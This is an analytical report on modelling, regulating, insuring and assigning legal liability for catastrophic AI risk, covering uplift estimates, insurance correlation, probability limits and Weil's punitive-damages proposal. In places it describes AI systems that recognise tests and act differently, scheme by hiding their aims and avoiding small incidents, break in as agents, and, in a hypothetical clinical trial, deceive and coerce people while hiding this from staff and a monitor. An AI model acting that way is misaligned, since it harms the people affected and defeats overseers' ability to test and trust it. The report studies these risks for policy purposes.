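Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year. Each attack has five steps, each step has a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $1 million. About 31 attacks succeed (1,000 × 0.5⁵), causing $31 million in damage. If AI raises the success rate of every step to 60%, about 78 attacks succeed and the damage rises to $78 million. If AI raises the rate of only one step to 60%, the damage rises to about $38 million. Defenders can use a model like this to see which improvements in AI matter most and where blocking a single step would help.

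The cyberattack study used two existing hacking tests and took its estimates partly from human experts and partly from AI models playing experts. It found that AI increased the estimated risk across the types of attack. In some scenarios the increase came from new capabilities, and in others it came from attackers making more attempts or less skilled people taking part. Cyberattacks are a favourable case for the method because analysts can estimate the starting numbers from many past attacks.

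### Stories for underwriters

For catastrophes with no past cases, Carpenter and colleagues propose a method called dark speculation. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story about a possible disaster. Underwriters, who judge risks for insurers, estimate how often such a disaster would happen and how much it would cost, and update their estimates as real disasters occur. The agency combines everything into an overall estimate, publishes it with the story, and starts again with a new story.

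The US government's terrorism insurance programme already runs a similar exercise. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses an AI system to develop a poison and releases it on the New York subway.

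The loss model is standard in insurance. If a type of disaster happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. For example, a $100 billion disaster that happens once in 200 years has an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios and notices only a fraction π of this risk underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, which in this example is $400 million a year if π is 20%.

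The model shows the benefit of speculation if the underwriters' estimates are right on average. The terrorism exercise is only limited evidence that they are, because insurers in it mainly estimate the size of the losses, not their probability. A detailed scenario makes the size easier to estimate, since insurers know which buildings they cover near that corner in Atlanta, but it makes the frequency harder to judge. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that minute is practically zero, so the underwriters have to decide which other attacks count as the same type. If two scenarios overlap, adding their expected losses counts some disasters twice.

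The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which Weitzman and Taleb doubted for some catastrophes. And it treats disasters as a series in which another can always follow, but extinction can happen only once. Dark speculation is therefore better suited to analyzing the poisoning of a subway system than an existential catastrophe.

### What the specialists say is missing

The workshop paper lists many unsolved problems. It concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways people could lose control of AI. Its 11 authors include Wisakanto, Lohn and several researchers behind the cyberattack models, so the list mostly reflects the concerns of people who want risk modelling to succeed.

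The most basic problem is that analysts can't list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system could fail. A reactor does one job in one place, while people use the same AI system to write software, run experiments and give advice. Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" accidents is little help, because AI systems change too quickly to build up a track record as reactors have. According to Jackson and colleagues, participants thought that many current risk models might therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Such models can still help a developer compare safeguards, but they are much less suitable for certifying that a system is safe.

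Tests of AI systems are also harder to interpret than tests of pumps, because an AI model may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests in a row. If the tests resemble real use, its failure rate is almost certainly below 3 in 10,000. But if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results can't be used to estimate its failure rate in real use.

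Attacks can also involve common causes. Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1 time in 1,000. If one underlying skill decides all three, it succeeds 1 time in 10. Analysts could try to estimate each connection, but a model with five uncertain numbers has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45.

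The models also describe a single moment. In a real attack, defenders respond and the attackers then adapt. Analysts could include these reactions, but they would need many more estimates, for which there is even less data. Some workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building when there was so little evidence.

Even a well-designed model needs checking against real outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system, and the other catastrophes in question have not happened either. Jackson and colleagues recognise that no one can show a model of catastrophic risk is accurate without observing the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

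Some researchers suggest checking the parts of a risk model separately. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some beginners access to an AI model and compare their progress on a hacking task with that of people who don't have it. The result can confirm or correct one step in the risk model. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the risk estimate, though a risk model can pass this check and still be wrong about the world.

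Another suggestion is to build several models and look for conclusions they share. Suppose one model puts the yearly damage from AI-enabled attacks at $1 billion and another at $50 billion, but in both models, safeguard A prevents 20% of the damage and safeguard B prevents 10%. If the safeguards cost the same, a government could choose A over B without knowing which model was right. It would still not know whether A was worth buying. If A cost $1 billion a year, it would prevent $10 billion of damage under the second model but only $200 million under the first. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if their builders relied on the same experts or made the same mistake.

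### Whether small incidents predict large ones

In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators stopped the leak in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The lesson from Davis-Besse had not reached the operators there, who misunderstood what was happening, and about half the core melted.

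Incidents like the one at Davis-Besse can also help analysts estimate the risk of a meltdown. Analysts find the incident on an event tree, see which safeguards were still working, and calculate the chance that those would have failed too. If a country's reactors had ten such incidents a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging a core, analysts would expect one damaged core per century.

Analysts can't yet estimate the probability that the Hugging Face incident would have led to something much worse, because there is no agreed event tree from a break-in by AI agents to a global catastrophe. Some of the necessary steps might be easy for a more capable system, and others might be impossible. The incident is still useful evidence about particular assumptions, such as whether agents stay isolated.

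Without an event tree, an analyst could try to extrapolate from the sizes of past incidents, as scientists do with asteroids. Suppose 100 AI incidents have each cost more than $1 million, and 10 of them cost more than $10 million. If the number of incidents keeps falling by a factor of ten with each tenfold increase in cost, another 100 such incidents would have about a 1 in a million chance of including one that costs more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

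This estimate is extremely sensitive to chance. If 10 of 100 incidents were large, the true share could easily be 5% or 17%. Extrapolating from $1 million to $100 trillion takes eight tenfold increases, so any error in the share compounds eight times. The chance of a $100 trillion incident is about 1 in 14,000 if the share is 17%, and about 1 in 250 million if it is 5%. Both figures assume that the largest disasters come from the same process as the small ones, which is reasonable for asteroids but may not be for AI.

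The records are also poor. Jackson and colleagues note that public reports often leave out what the AI system did, that companies may choose which incidents to disclose, and that sources give very different figures for the damage. Databases of software weaknesses usually don't record whether an AI helped find or exploit them.

A low number of incidents could be misleading. A scheming AI system, meaning one that hides its real aims until it can act on them successfully, would avoid causing small incidents that might give it away. Carpenter and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their loss model, which assumes that past disasters don't affect the timing of the next one. They suggest that this assumption may fairly describe a scheming AI, because such a system would try to be unpredictable. A count of incidents also wouldn't show how close society was to the gradual kind of collapse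 that Kasirzadeh describes.

### Setting a limit on the risk

In other industries, regulators set numerical limits and compare the results of risk assessments with them. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying immediately in an accident. The commission's staff use two benchmarks: a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of core damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large, early release of radioactive material. Wisakanto and colleagues mention that some aviation requirements limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

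These limits apply to accidents that societies can survive. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage every year, one core would be damaged about every 25 years. The same yearly probability of human extinction would add up to about 1% over a century, and with today's population of 8 billion, the expected loss would be 800,000 people each year. A limit for extinction would therefore have to be far lower to keep expected deaths as low as regulators accept elsewhere, and lower again if future generations count.

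The limits that governments and companies have set for AI mostly don't specify probabilities. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. It requires large developers to assess the risk of such events but sets no maximum probability. Companies' safety policies usually set thresholds for what a system can do, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues object that this phrase is too vague to enforce consistently.

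Touzet and colleagues describe a system closer to nuclear regulation. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a preset limit before allowing a release. Touzet and colleagues leave the limit to policymakers, because how much risk to accept is a political choice. In an earlier paper, Jackson, Raman and several other researchers proposed expressing limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks as probabilities, calculated with a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the chance of each event depends on others. The network would let analysts include some common causes, although someone would still have to estimate the strength of each connection.

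Regulators rarely rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the danger is. For example, a regulator might require a reactor to withstand a specified earthquake without calculating how often one will occur. AI developers can't yet offer many guarantees of this kind because they don't understand the internal workings of their systems well enough to prove what they will never do. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

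Suppose a government limited the chance of a particular AI system causing a catastrophe to 1 in a million per year. To show compliance directly, with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 3 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Running many copies at once would provide those years sooner, but only if the copies failed independently and the test conditions matched real use. The developer could also try to estimate the risk from the rates of smaller failures. But three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100 meet the limit only if their failures never share a cause, and the developer would also have to show that no route to catastrophe bypassed all three. The developer might have to repeat much of this work after a major update to the system.

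A regulator could still use an incomplete risk assessment to reject a system. If well-supported estimates put a single route to catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, the system exceeds the limit even if the analysts have missed other routes. But a well-supported estimate of 1 in 10 million a year for all the known routes together would not establish that the system is safe enough, because the analysts might have overlooked a more likely route.

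## Whether AI catastrophe can be insured

An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, so it has a stronger reason than most forecasters to get its estimates right. By mid-2026, insurers across the United States had filed forms with state regulators that would let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A smaller group was selling special AI policies, mostly with limits far below what a large AI developer might have to pay.

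### Eight criteria and three losses

In 1982, Baruch Berliner published eight criteria for an insurable risk, and researchers have since applied them to cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and climate change. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortened version to sort AI risks.

The table below applies all eight criteria to three losses. In the first, a shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop doesn't owe, costing the shop $20,000. In the second, a faulty update to one AI model disrupts thousands of firms that rely on it. The third is human extinction.

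| Criterion | Chatbot's error | Failure of a shared model | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are random and independent | Mostly | No, one fault hits thousands of firms together | No, one event kills everyone |
| The insurer could bear the largest possible loss | Yes | Only with a cap | No |
| The average loss per event is moderate | Yes, thousands of dollars | No, possibly billions | No |
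| Losses are frequent enough to learn from | Yes | Not yet | No, the first is also the last |
| The customer doesn't know much more than the insurer | Roughly true if the insurer tests the chatbot | The customer knows little, but the model's provider knows far more than either | Developers know more than insurers, but nobody knows much |
| The premium covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Yes | Doubtful | No meaningful premium exists |
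| The limits on cover are acceptable to customers | Yes | Often too low | No payout would help |
| Cover is compatible with law and public policy | Yes, unless somebody caused the loss on purpose | Usually | Cover might suggest that somebody had dealt with the danger |

The chatbot's error is close to an ordinary business risk, and insurers have covered similar ones for years. According to Leung and colleagues, Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, has offered cover since 2018 for model drift, in which an AI system becomes less accurate as the world changes. But if hundreds of shops rent the same model and that model tends to invent refunds, the errors are no longer independent, and the first kind of loss starts to resemble the second.

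The criterion about knowledge covers two problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. Suppose half the shops test their chatbots and have an expected loss of $400 a year, while the other half don't and have an expected loss of $1,600. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $1,000. The careful shops may then drop out, leaving the insurer with customers who cost $1,600 each. This is adverse selection. Moral hazard means that people with insurance take less care. A shop may stop checking its chatbot's answers once the insurer pays for the mistakes. Insurers can reduce both problems by testing the chatbot before they set a price and by making the shop pay the first part of every loss.

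Neither remedy works well for a shared model. The shop can't inspect how the provider tests its updates, and the shop's own care has little effect on whether an update goes wrong.

### What a small correlation does

The pool of 10,000 houses from the start of the report had an expected loss of $300 per house and a standard deviation of only $95 for the average claim. That calculation assumed independent fires. If every pair of houses has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average claim is

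σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation for one house, about $9,480, and n is the number of houses. When ρ is zero, this is σ/√n, the formula for independent fires. When ρ is above zero, the result can never fall below σ × √ρ, however many houses join.

| Houses in the pool | Independent fires | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $948 | $1,338 |
| 10,000 | $95 | $953 |
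| 1 million | $9 | $948 |

With a correlation of 0.01, if one house burns down, the chance that any other particular house burns in the same year is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. In a pool of 10,000 houses, this makes the standard deviation of the average claim ten times larger, and adding another 990,000 houses reduces it by only $5. Uncertainty about the fire rate has the same effect, so the insurer that didn't know the rate for a new building material was in the same position as one facing a correlation of about 0.002.

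AI could produce much larger correlations. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance per year of a claim caused by its own AI system. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, give or take about $10 million. Now suppose that 4,000 of the firms use the same model, and that there is also a 1% chance each year that a bad update leads all 4,000 to make a claim. This adds only $40 million to the expected yearly loss, but in the year of the bad update the insurer owes an extra $4 billion, which is more than 28 years of fair premiums.

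These numbers are invented, but firms do depend on a few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, puts the share of deployments that rely on three providers of AI models at over 80%. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new insurability problem that AI has created. They quote a Financial Times report on Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but can't readily price a provider's mistake that spreads to many companies.

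### Capital for the worst year

An insurer also needs capital, which is money to pay claims that exceed its premiums. For the 10,000 independent houses, $3 million of capital would pay for ten more fires than expected. Investors could lose this money, so they want a return for the risk. If they ask for an extra 5% a year, the capital adds $15 to each owner's premium.

Fully insuring the same town would be much more expensive if one fire could destroy all of it. Even a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of such a fire would produce a correlation of about 0.01 between losses on different houses. To be sure of paying every claim, the insurer would need about $3 billion of capital, and a 5% return on that would cost $15,000 per house each year, fifty times the expected loss.

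Real insurers avoid this by covering many towns. The same $3 billion can back policies in a hundred towns because they are very unlikely to burn in the same year. Reinsurers do this globally, balancing hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan. AI failures would be much harder to balance this way if firms in both places use the same model. A crisis severe enough to disrupt firms everywhere could also reduce the value of the insurer's investments just when it had to sell them to pay claims.

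Fat tails further increase the capital an insurer needs. Suppose an insurer that can survive 99 years out of 100 wants to survive 9,999 out of 10,000. If total claims follow a normal curve, its safety margin above the average has to grow by about 60%. If they follow a Pareto distribution with shape 3, the claims it must be able to pay are nearly five times larger, and with shape 1.5, about 22 times larger.

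Pooling also helps less when losses have fat tails. With thin tails, combining a million independent policies reduces the safety margin needed per policy by a factor of 1,000. With a tail shape of 1.5, the factor is about 100. With a tail shape of 1, pooling doesn't reduce the margin.

Nobody knows the shape of the tail for AI losses. Trout and colleagues see signs that it is getting fatter, because the worst incidents have progressed from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But far more people were also using AI by 2025, and a larger number of incidents will usually include a worse one even if the tail hasn't changed. An insurer that has to set its capital now must do so without knowing which explanation is right.

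The industry also cannot use all its capital for one disaster. *Can insurers pay for the "big one"?*, an older study of US property and liability insurers, considered catastrophic losses of around $100 billion. It measured capacity by how much insurers could pay after a loss of a given size, and found that capacity is greatest when each insurer's losses are perfectly correlated with the industry's. For example, ten insurers with $10 billion each could pay a $100 billion loss if it fell on them equally. If it fell on only two of them, those two could pay $20 billion, and the other eight would owe nothing.

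### Why extinction is a different kind of failure

With enough capital, insurers could cover a fire that burns down a whole town, though owners might refuse to pay the premiums. No amount of capital would make extinction insurable, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

An insurer also could not make up the loss from extinction later, because no customers, investors or lenders would be left. After a terrible year, an insurer can borrow, attract new investors and raise its premiums, so future customers help to rebuild its capital.

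The price of such a policy would also fail to reflect the risk. A company that promised to pay $1 trillion if AI kills everyone would never have to pay, so it would need no capital, and any premium would be pure profit. Competitors could offer the same promise for less until the price was close to zero, whether the chance of extinction was 10% or one in a billion. By contrast, the premium for the burning town is too high for customers but still reflects the danger.

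The survivors of an unrecoverable collapse might have no insurers, courts or usable money, and a permanent tyranny might have no interest in enforcing a contract against itself.

Insurance has a limited role in a global catastrophe from which the world recovers. If a disaster killed 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, and insurers owed $1 million for each death, the claims would total $80 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. Survivors could pay only by giving up a large part of their income for a long time, which would require a government rather than an insurer. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* accepts that insurance may be largely irrelevant if AI causes civilisation-scale harm. It adds that most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic, and insurers are arguing about who should pay for those.

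### What insurers covered in 2026

Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk covered by insurance is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. For example, if a firm's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer's claim might belong under the firm's cyber policy, its professional liability policy or neither. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputes over claims.

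Silent cover is also dangerous for insurers, because they haven't charged for the risk and may not know how much of it they hold. One model failure could lead to claims under several types of policy sold by different departments.

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, they realised that policies written for other purposes might cover cyber losses. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, pushed its members to state explicitly whether their policies covered such losses.

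Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them, all for general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims by outsiders. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage caused by a firm's products or completed work. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

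Bloomberg Law cites a review of insurers' filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover, because insurers can file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, also describes insurers preparing to exclude AI. Customers are resisting, and Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere.

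The law firm Stewarts, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), looked at how insurance policies might apply to an event like the July break-in at Hugging Face. It found that AI exclusions were not yet common in cyber policies, so the victim's policy could still cover lost business and the cost of restoring data. The company whose agents did the damage would be less likely to be covered, because its professional liability policy would usually require proof that the company itself had done something wrong, which is harder to show when an agent acts on its own.

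Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that the market was dividing AI risks into those insurers openly cover, those older policies might cover, those insurers exclude, and a few that don't fit existing private insurance. Their results describe insurers' public claims, and the actual policies may cover less. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and that others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. That exclusion could remove much of the cover for modern AI.

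The amounts on offer are small compared with what developers might owe:

- Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has a limit of up to $50 million, as Hindustan Times reports.
- In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. It was considering setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits itself.
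- George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Small firms have more choice. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell from January 2027 to small and medium-sized US firms that use AI agents. The policy would cover events such as an agent sending a payment to the wrong place.

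Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned of a possible shortage of insurance cover when it registered to sell shares on the stock market. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* dates the registration statement to 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In a passage quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

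The passage is evidence about insurance, because Anthropic is a potential buyer and its account matches that of Lewin-Smith, a seller. It isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of before selling shares. Despite the warning, Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

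AI losses so far have been much smaller. The insurer Allianz Commercial has seen AI-related claims worth millions of euros, and thinks the kinds of cases it is tracking could cost the whole industry around $100 million, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Current claims wouldn't put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz argues that the true figure is higher because insurers often record AI losses as fraud or cyberattacks. It also cites a database in which yearly AI incidents rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025.

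RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, while the lawsuits mostly concerned intellectual property. Insurers can use these records to price coverage for chatbot errors or copyright claims, but the records contain little about the failure of a model that many organizations use. RAND identified five ways AI losses could accumulate across different types of insurance.

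### The case for cover in the billions

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they work together. Insurers already split coverage for large companies into "towers", where one insurer pays the first $50 million of a loss, another pays the next $50 million, and so on. Twenty layers of that size would provide $1 billion of coverage.

The difficulty is persuading twenty insurers to join. Insurers usually set prices from years of past claims, but Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. Claims from two years ago involve systems that few customers still use. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price policies from tests of the current system, much as cyber insurers hire people to try to break into a customer's network. Testing would work best for ordinary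 errors, and less well when a model can recognise a test.

They also want insurers to share data on incidents, agree on standard definitions and build models of how losses could spread. No insurer has much reason to pay for these alone, because its competitors would benefit too. But insurers have cooperated before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products, which were causing fires. Later, the Closed Claims Project collected medical malpractice claims from many insurers and used them to find safer practices, which helped reduce deaths.

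Both precedents involved accidents that happened often and to one building or patient at a time. Trout and colleagues consider losses from an AI provider's failure currently uninsurable and recommend that insurers exclude them for now. The billions of dollars of cover they hope for would protect a bank whose own AI agents made an expensive mistake, but at first it might not protect the same bank if its model provider failed.

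One proposal calls for separate arrangements for the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. These include a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, along with catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government guarantees. According to the proposal, a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers then withdrew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

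The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm in the AI insurance business. Several co-authors also work there, and others come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers. Not all of them endorse every claim. Some of the people predicting a larger market would therefore gain from one, which is a reason to treat the 2030 date with caution. Their admission that AI is becoming harder to insure is more persuasive, because it works against their interests.

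### Whether insurers can prevent what they can't pay for

Besides paying claims, insurers inspect factories, give discounts for sprinklers and refuse customers who ignore safety codes. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" hope that insurers could police AI developers in the same way, even for catastrophes whose losses are too large to spread across a pool of policyholders.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an earlier paper that Trout says AIUC did not fund, sets out when insurance should reduce harm. Insurance gives a company less reason to be careful (moral hazard), but it also brings in an insurer that wants fewer claims and can demand precautions. Harm falls only if the second effect is larger. This is most likely when the company was already too careless, for example because it was racing competitors, its founders were overconfident, or it was judgment-proof,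 meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award.

Consider a developer that could pay at most $100 billion in compensation. Each year it has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve this chance. The safeguard would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year, so it is worth buying for society. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $50 million a year, which is less than it costs.

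Insurance could close the gap if the cover were large enough. With $500 billion of cover and a premium that reflected the risk, the safeguard would reduce the premium by $250 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard. With $5 billion of cover, in line with the hopes for 2030, the premium would fall by only $2.5 million, and with Munich Re's $50 million limit, it would fall by $25,000. Discounts on policies that small can encourage developers to prevent small accidents, but they barely affect how much developers spend to prevent a trillion-dollar one.

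An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that doesn't install the safeguard. Refusal is much more effective if the developer can't operate without insurance, because the law or its customers require it. But a rival insurer could win the developer's business by demanding fewer safeguards. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, preferably from one specialised mutual insurer. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else, since the developer would still risk losing money only from its own accidents.

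A mutual of five AI developers would be a poor way to spread losses. If one member caused a $50 billion accident, each might have to pay $10 billion. But that shared liability would give the other four a strong reason to inspect the member they trusted least, so the mutual could help prevent accidents even while spreading losses poorly. The inspectors would be competitors, though, and a developer might not want to show them how its best systems work. A mutual with too little capital would also be judgment-proof. If it had only $20 billion, it would lose everything in either a $20 billion accident or a $1 trillion one, so it would have little more reason to prevent the larger.

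Sceptics doubt that insurers would do the job well even with the right incentives. Trout describes examples, collected by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurance has limited power over AI safety.

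A recent American proposal shows how hidden information could become a problem. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could deny executives personal liability cover because of safety problems reported inside their company. This would give executives more reason to fix problems, but also to keep them from being written down.

An insurer would never have to pay claims after human extinction, so it would have no financial reason to demand precautions that helped only against extinction. It would still benefit from preventing smaller accidents, and some of the same precautions might reduce both dangers. For example, an insurer worried about $5 billion claims might insist that a developer stop its agents from reaching the internet during tests, which could also make it harder for a more capable system to escape. But a scheming AI system would cause no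 early claims to make insurers suspicious, and its developer might even have earned a discount for a good record.

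## Liability, fees and state guarantees for losses nobody can insure

A company that harms somebody usually has to pay damages, which gives it a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker if the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay in full. It can disappear if a catastrophe would destroy the courts or kill everyone who could sue. Legal scholars have therefore looked for ways to charge developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

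### When damages stop deterring

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in the magazine Noema that once a company is certain to go bankrupt, it has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he calls harms beyond that point "practically non-compensable". They include extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and accidents whose damages are too large to pay. At $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. Weil understood that insurance policies stop at around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths.

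He gives the example of a developer whose new system has a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, extinction costs $80,000 trillion. The expected loss is then $80 billion, which is more than the expected profit of $50 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 million. Its managers would die too, which may matter a great deal to them, but their lives are a tiny part of what is at stake.

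Under current US law, victims may struggle to collect damages even when the developer can pay. They usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. That is hard when nobody knows which precautions would make an advanced system safe. Courts also rarely consider whether a company should have built the system at all, just as they consider whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was necessary.

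Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts already treat blasting with dynamite this way. Strict liability would help more victims win their cases, but a bankrupt developer still couldn't pay them.

### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when their systems cause smaller accidents whose damages the developers can afford. If an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would make the developer compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

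For example, a system might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. It might also have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller, related accident. If the court charges $10 billion after the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment is 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion, the same as the expected harm. In general,

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × loss) / chance of the related accident

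Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and halves the chance of both events, saving society at least $500 million on average. If the smaller accident does $100 million of damage and the developer can pay at most $100 billion, the safeguard saves the developer only about $10 million under ordinary liability. Punitive damages of $10 billion would raise that saving by $500 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard.

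In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the staff and from another AI that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of the 100 participants. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

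This example leaves out the division by the chance of the accident. If the developer had only a 1 in 10 chance of facing such a lawsuit, its expected payment would be $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. The participants would also receive far more than they lost. Weil's longer paper behind the proposal, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), discusses sending part of the money to an AI safety fund.

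The developer must still be able to pay the damages. If it has $100 billion and the related accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a court can charge it for at most $10 billion of expected harm. With extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, that covers an extinction risk of about 1 in 8 million. Damages for a higher risk would bankrupt the developer and leave part of the risk uncharged. Even so, a developer that could lose $100 billion over a near miss has much more reason to be careful than one that would owe a few million.

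### Would courts and juries do it?

US courts award punitive damages only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The constitutional right to due process also limits the size of the award. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but in the clinical trial they are 200 times the compensation. Trout considers Weil's use of punitive damages unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional.

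Weil replies that punitive damages are mainly meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages don't deter enough, and that this purpose doesn't depend on malice. The scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument more than 20 years ago, but courts did not adopt it. Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt his either, so he looks mainly to legislatures. A law could drop the malice requirement and give developers advance warning, and that warning would answer part of the due-process objection.

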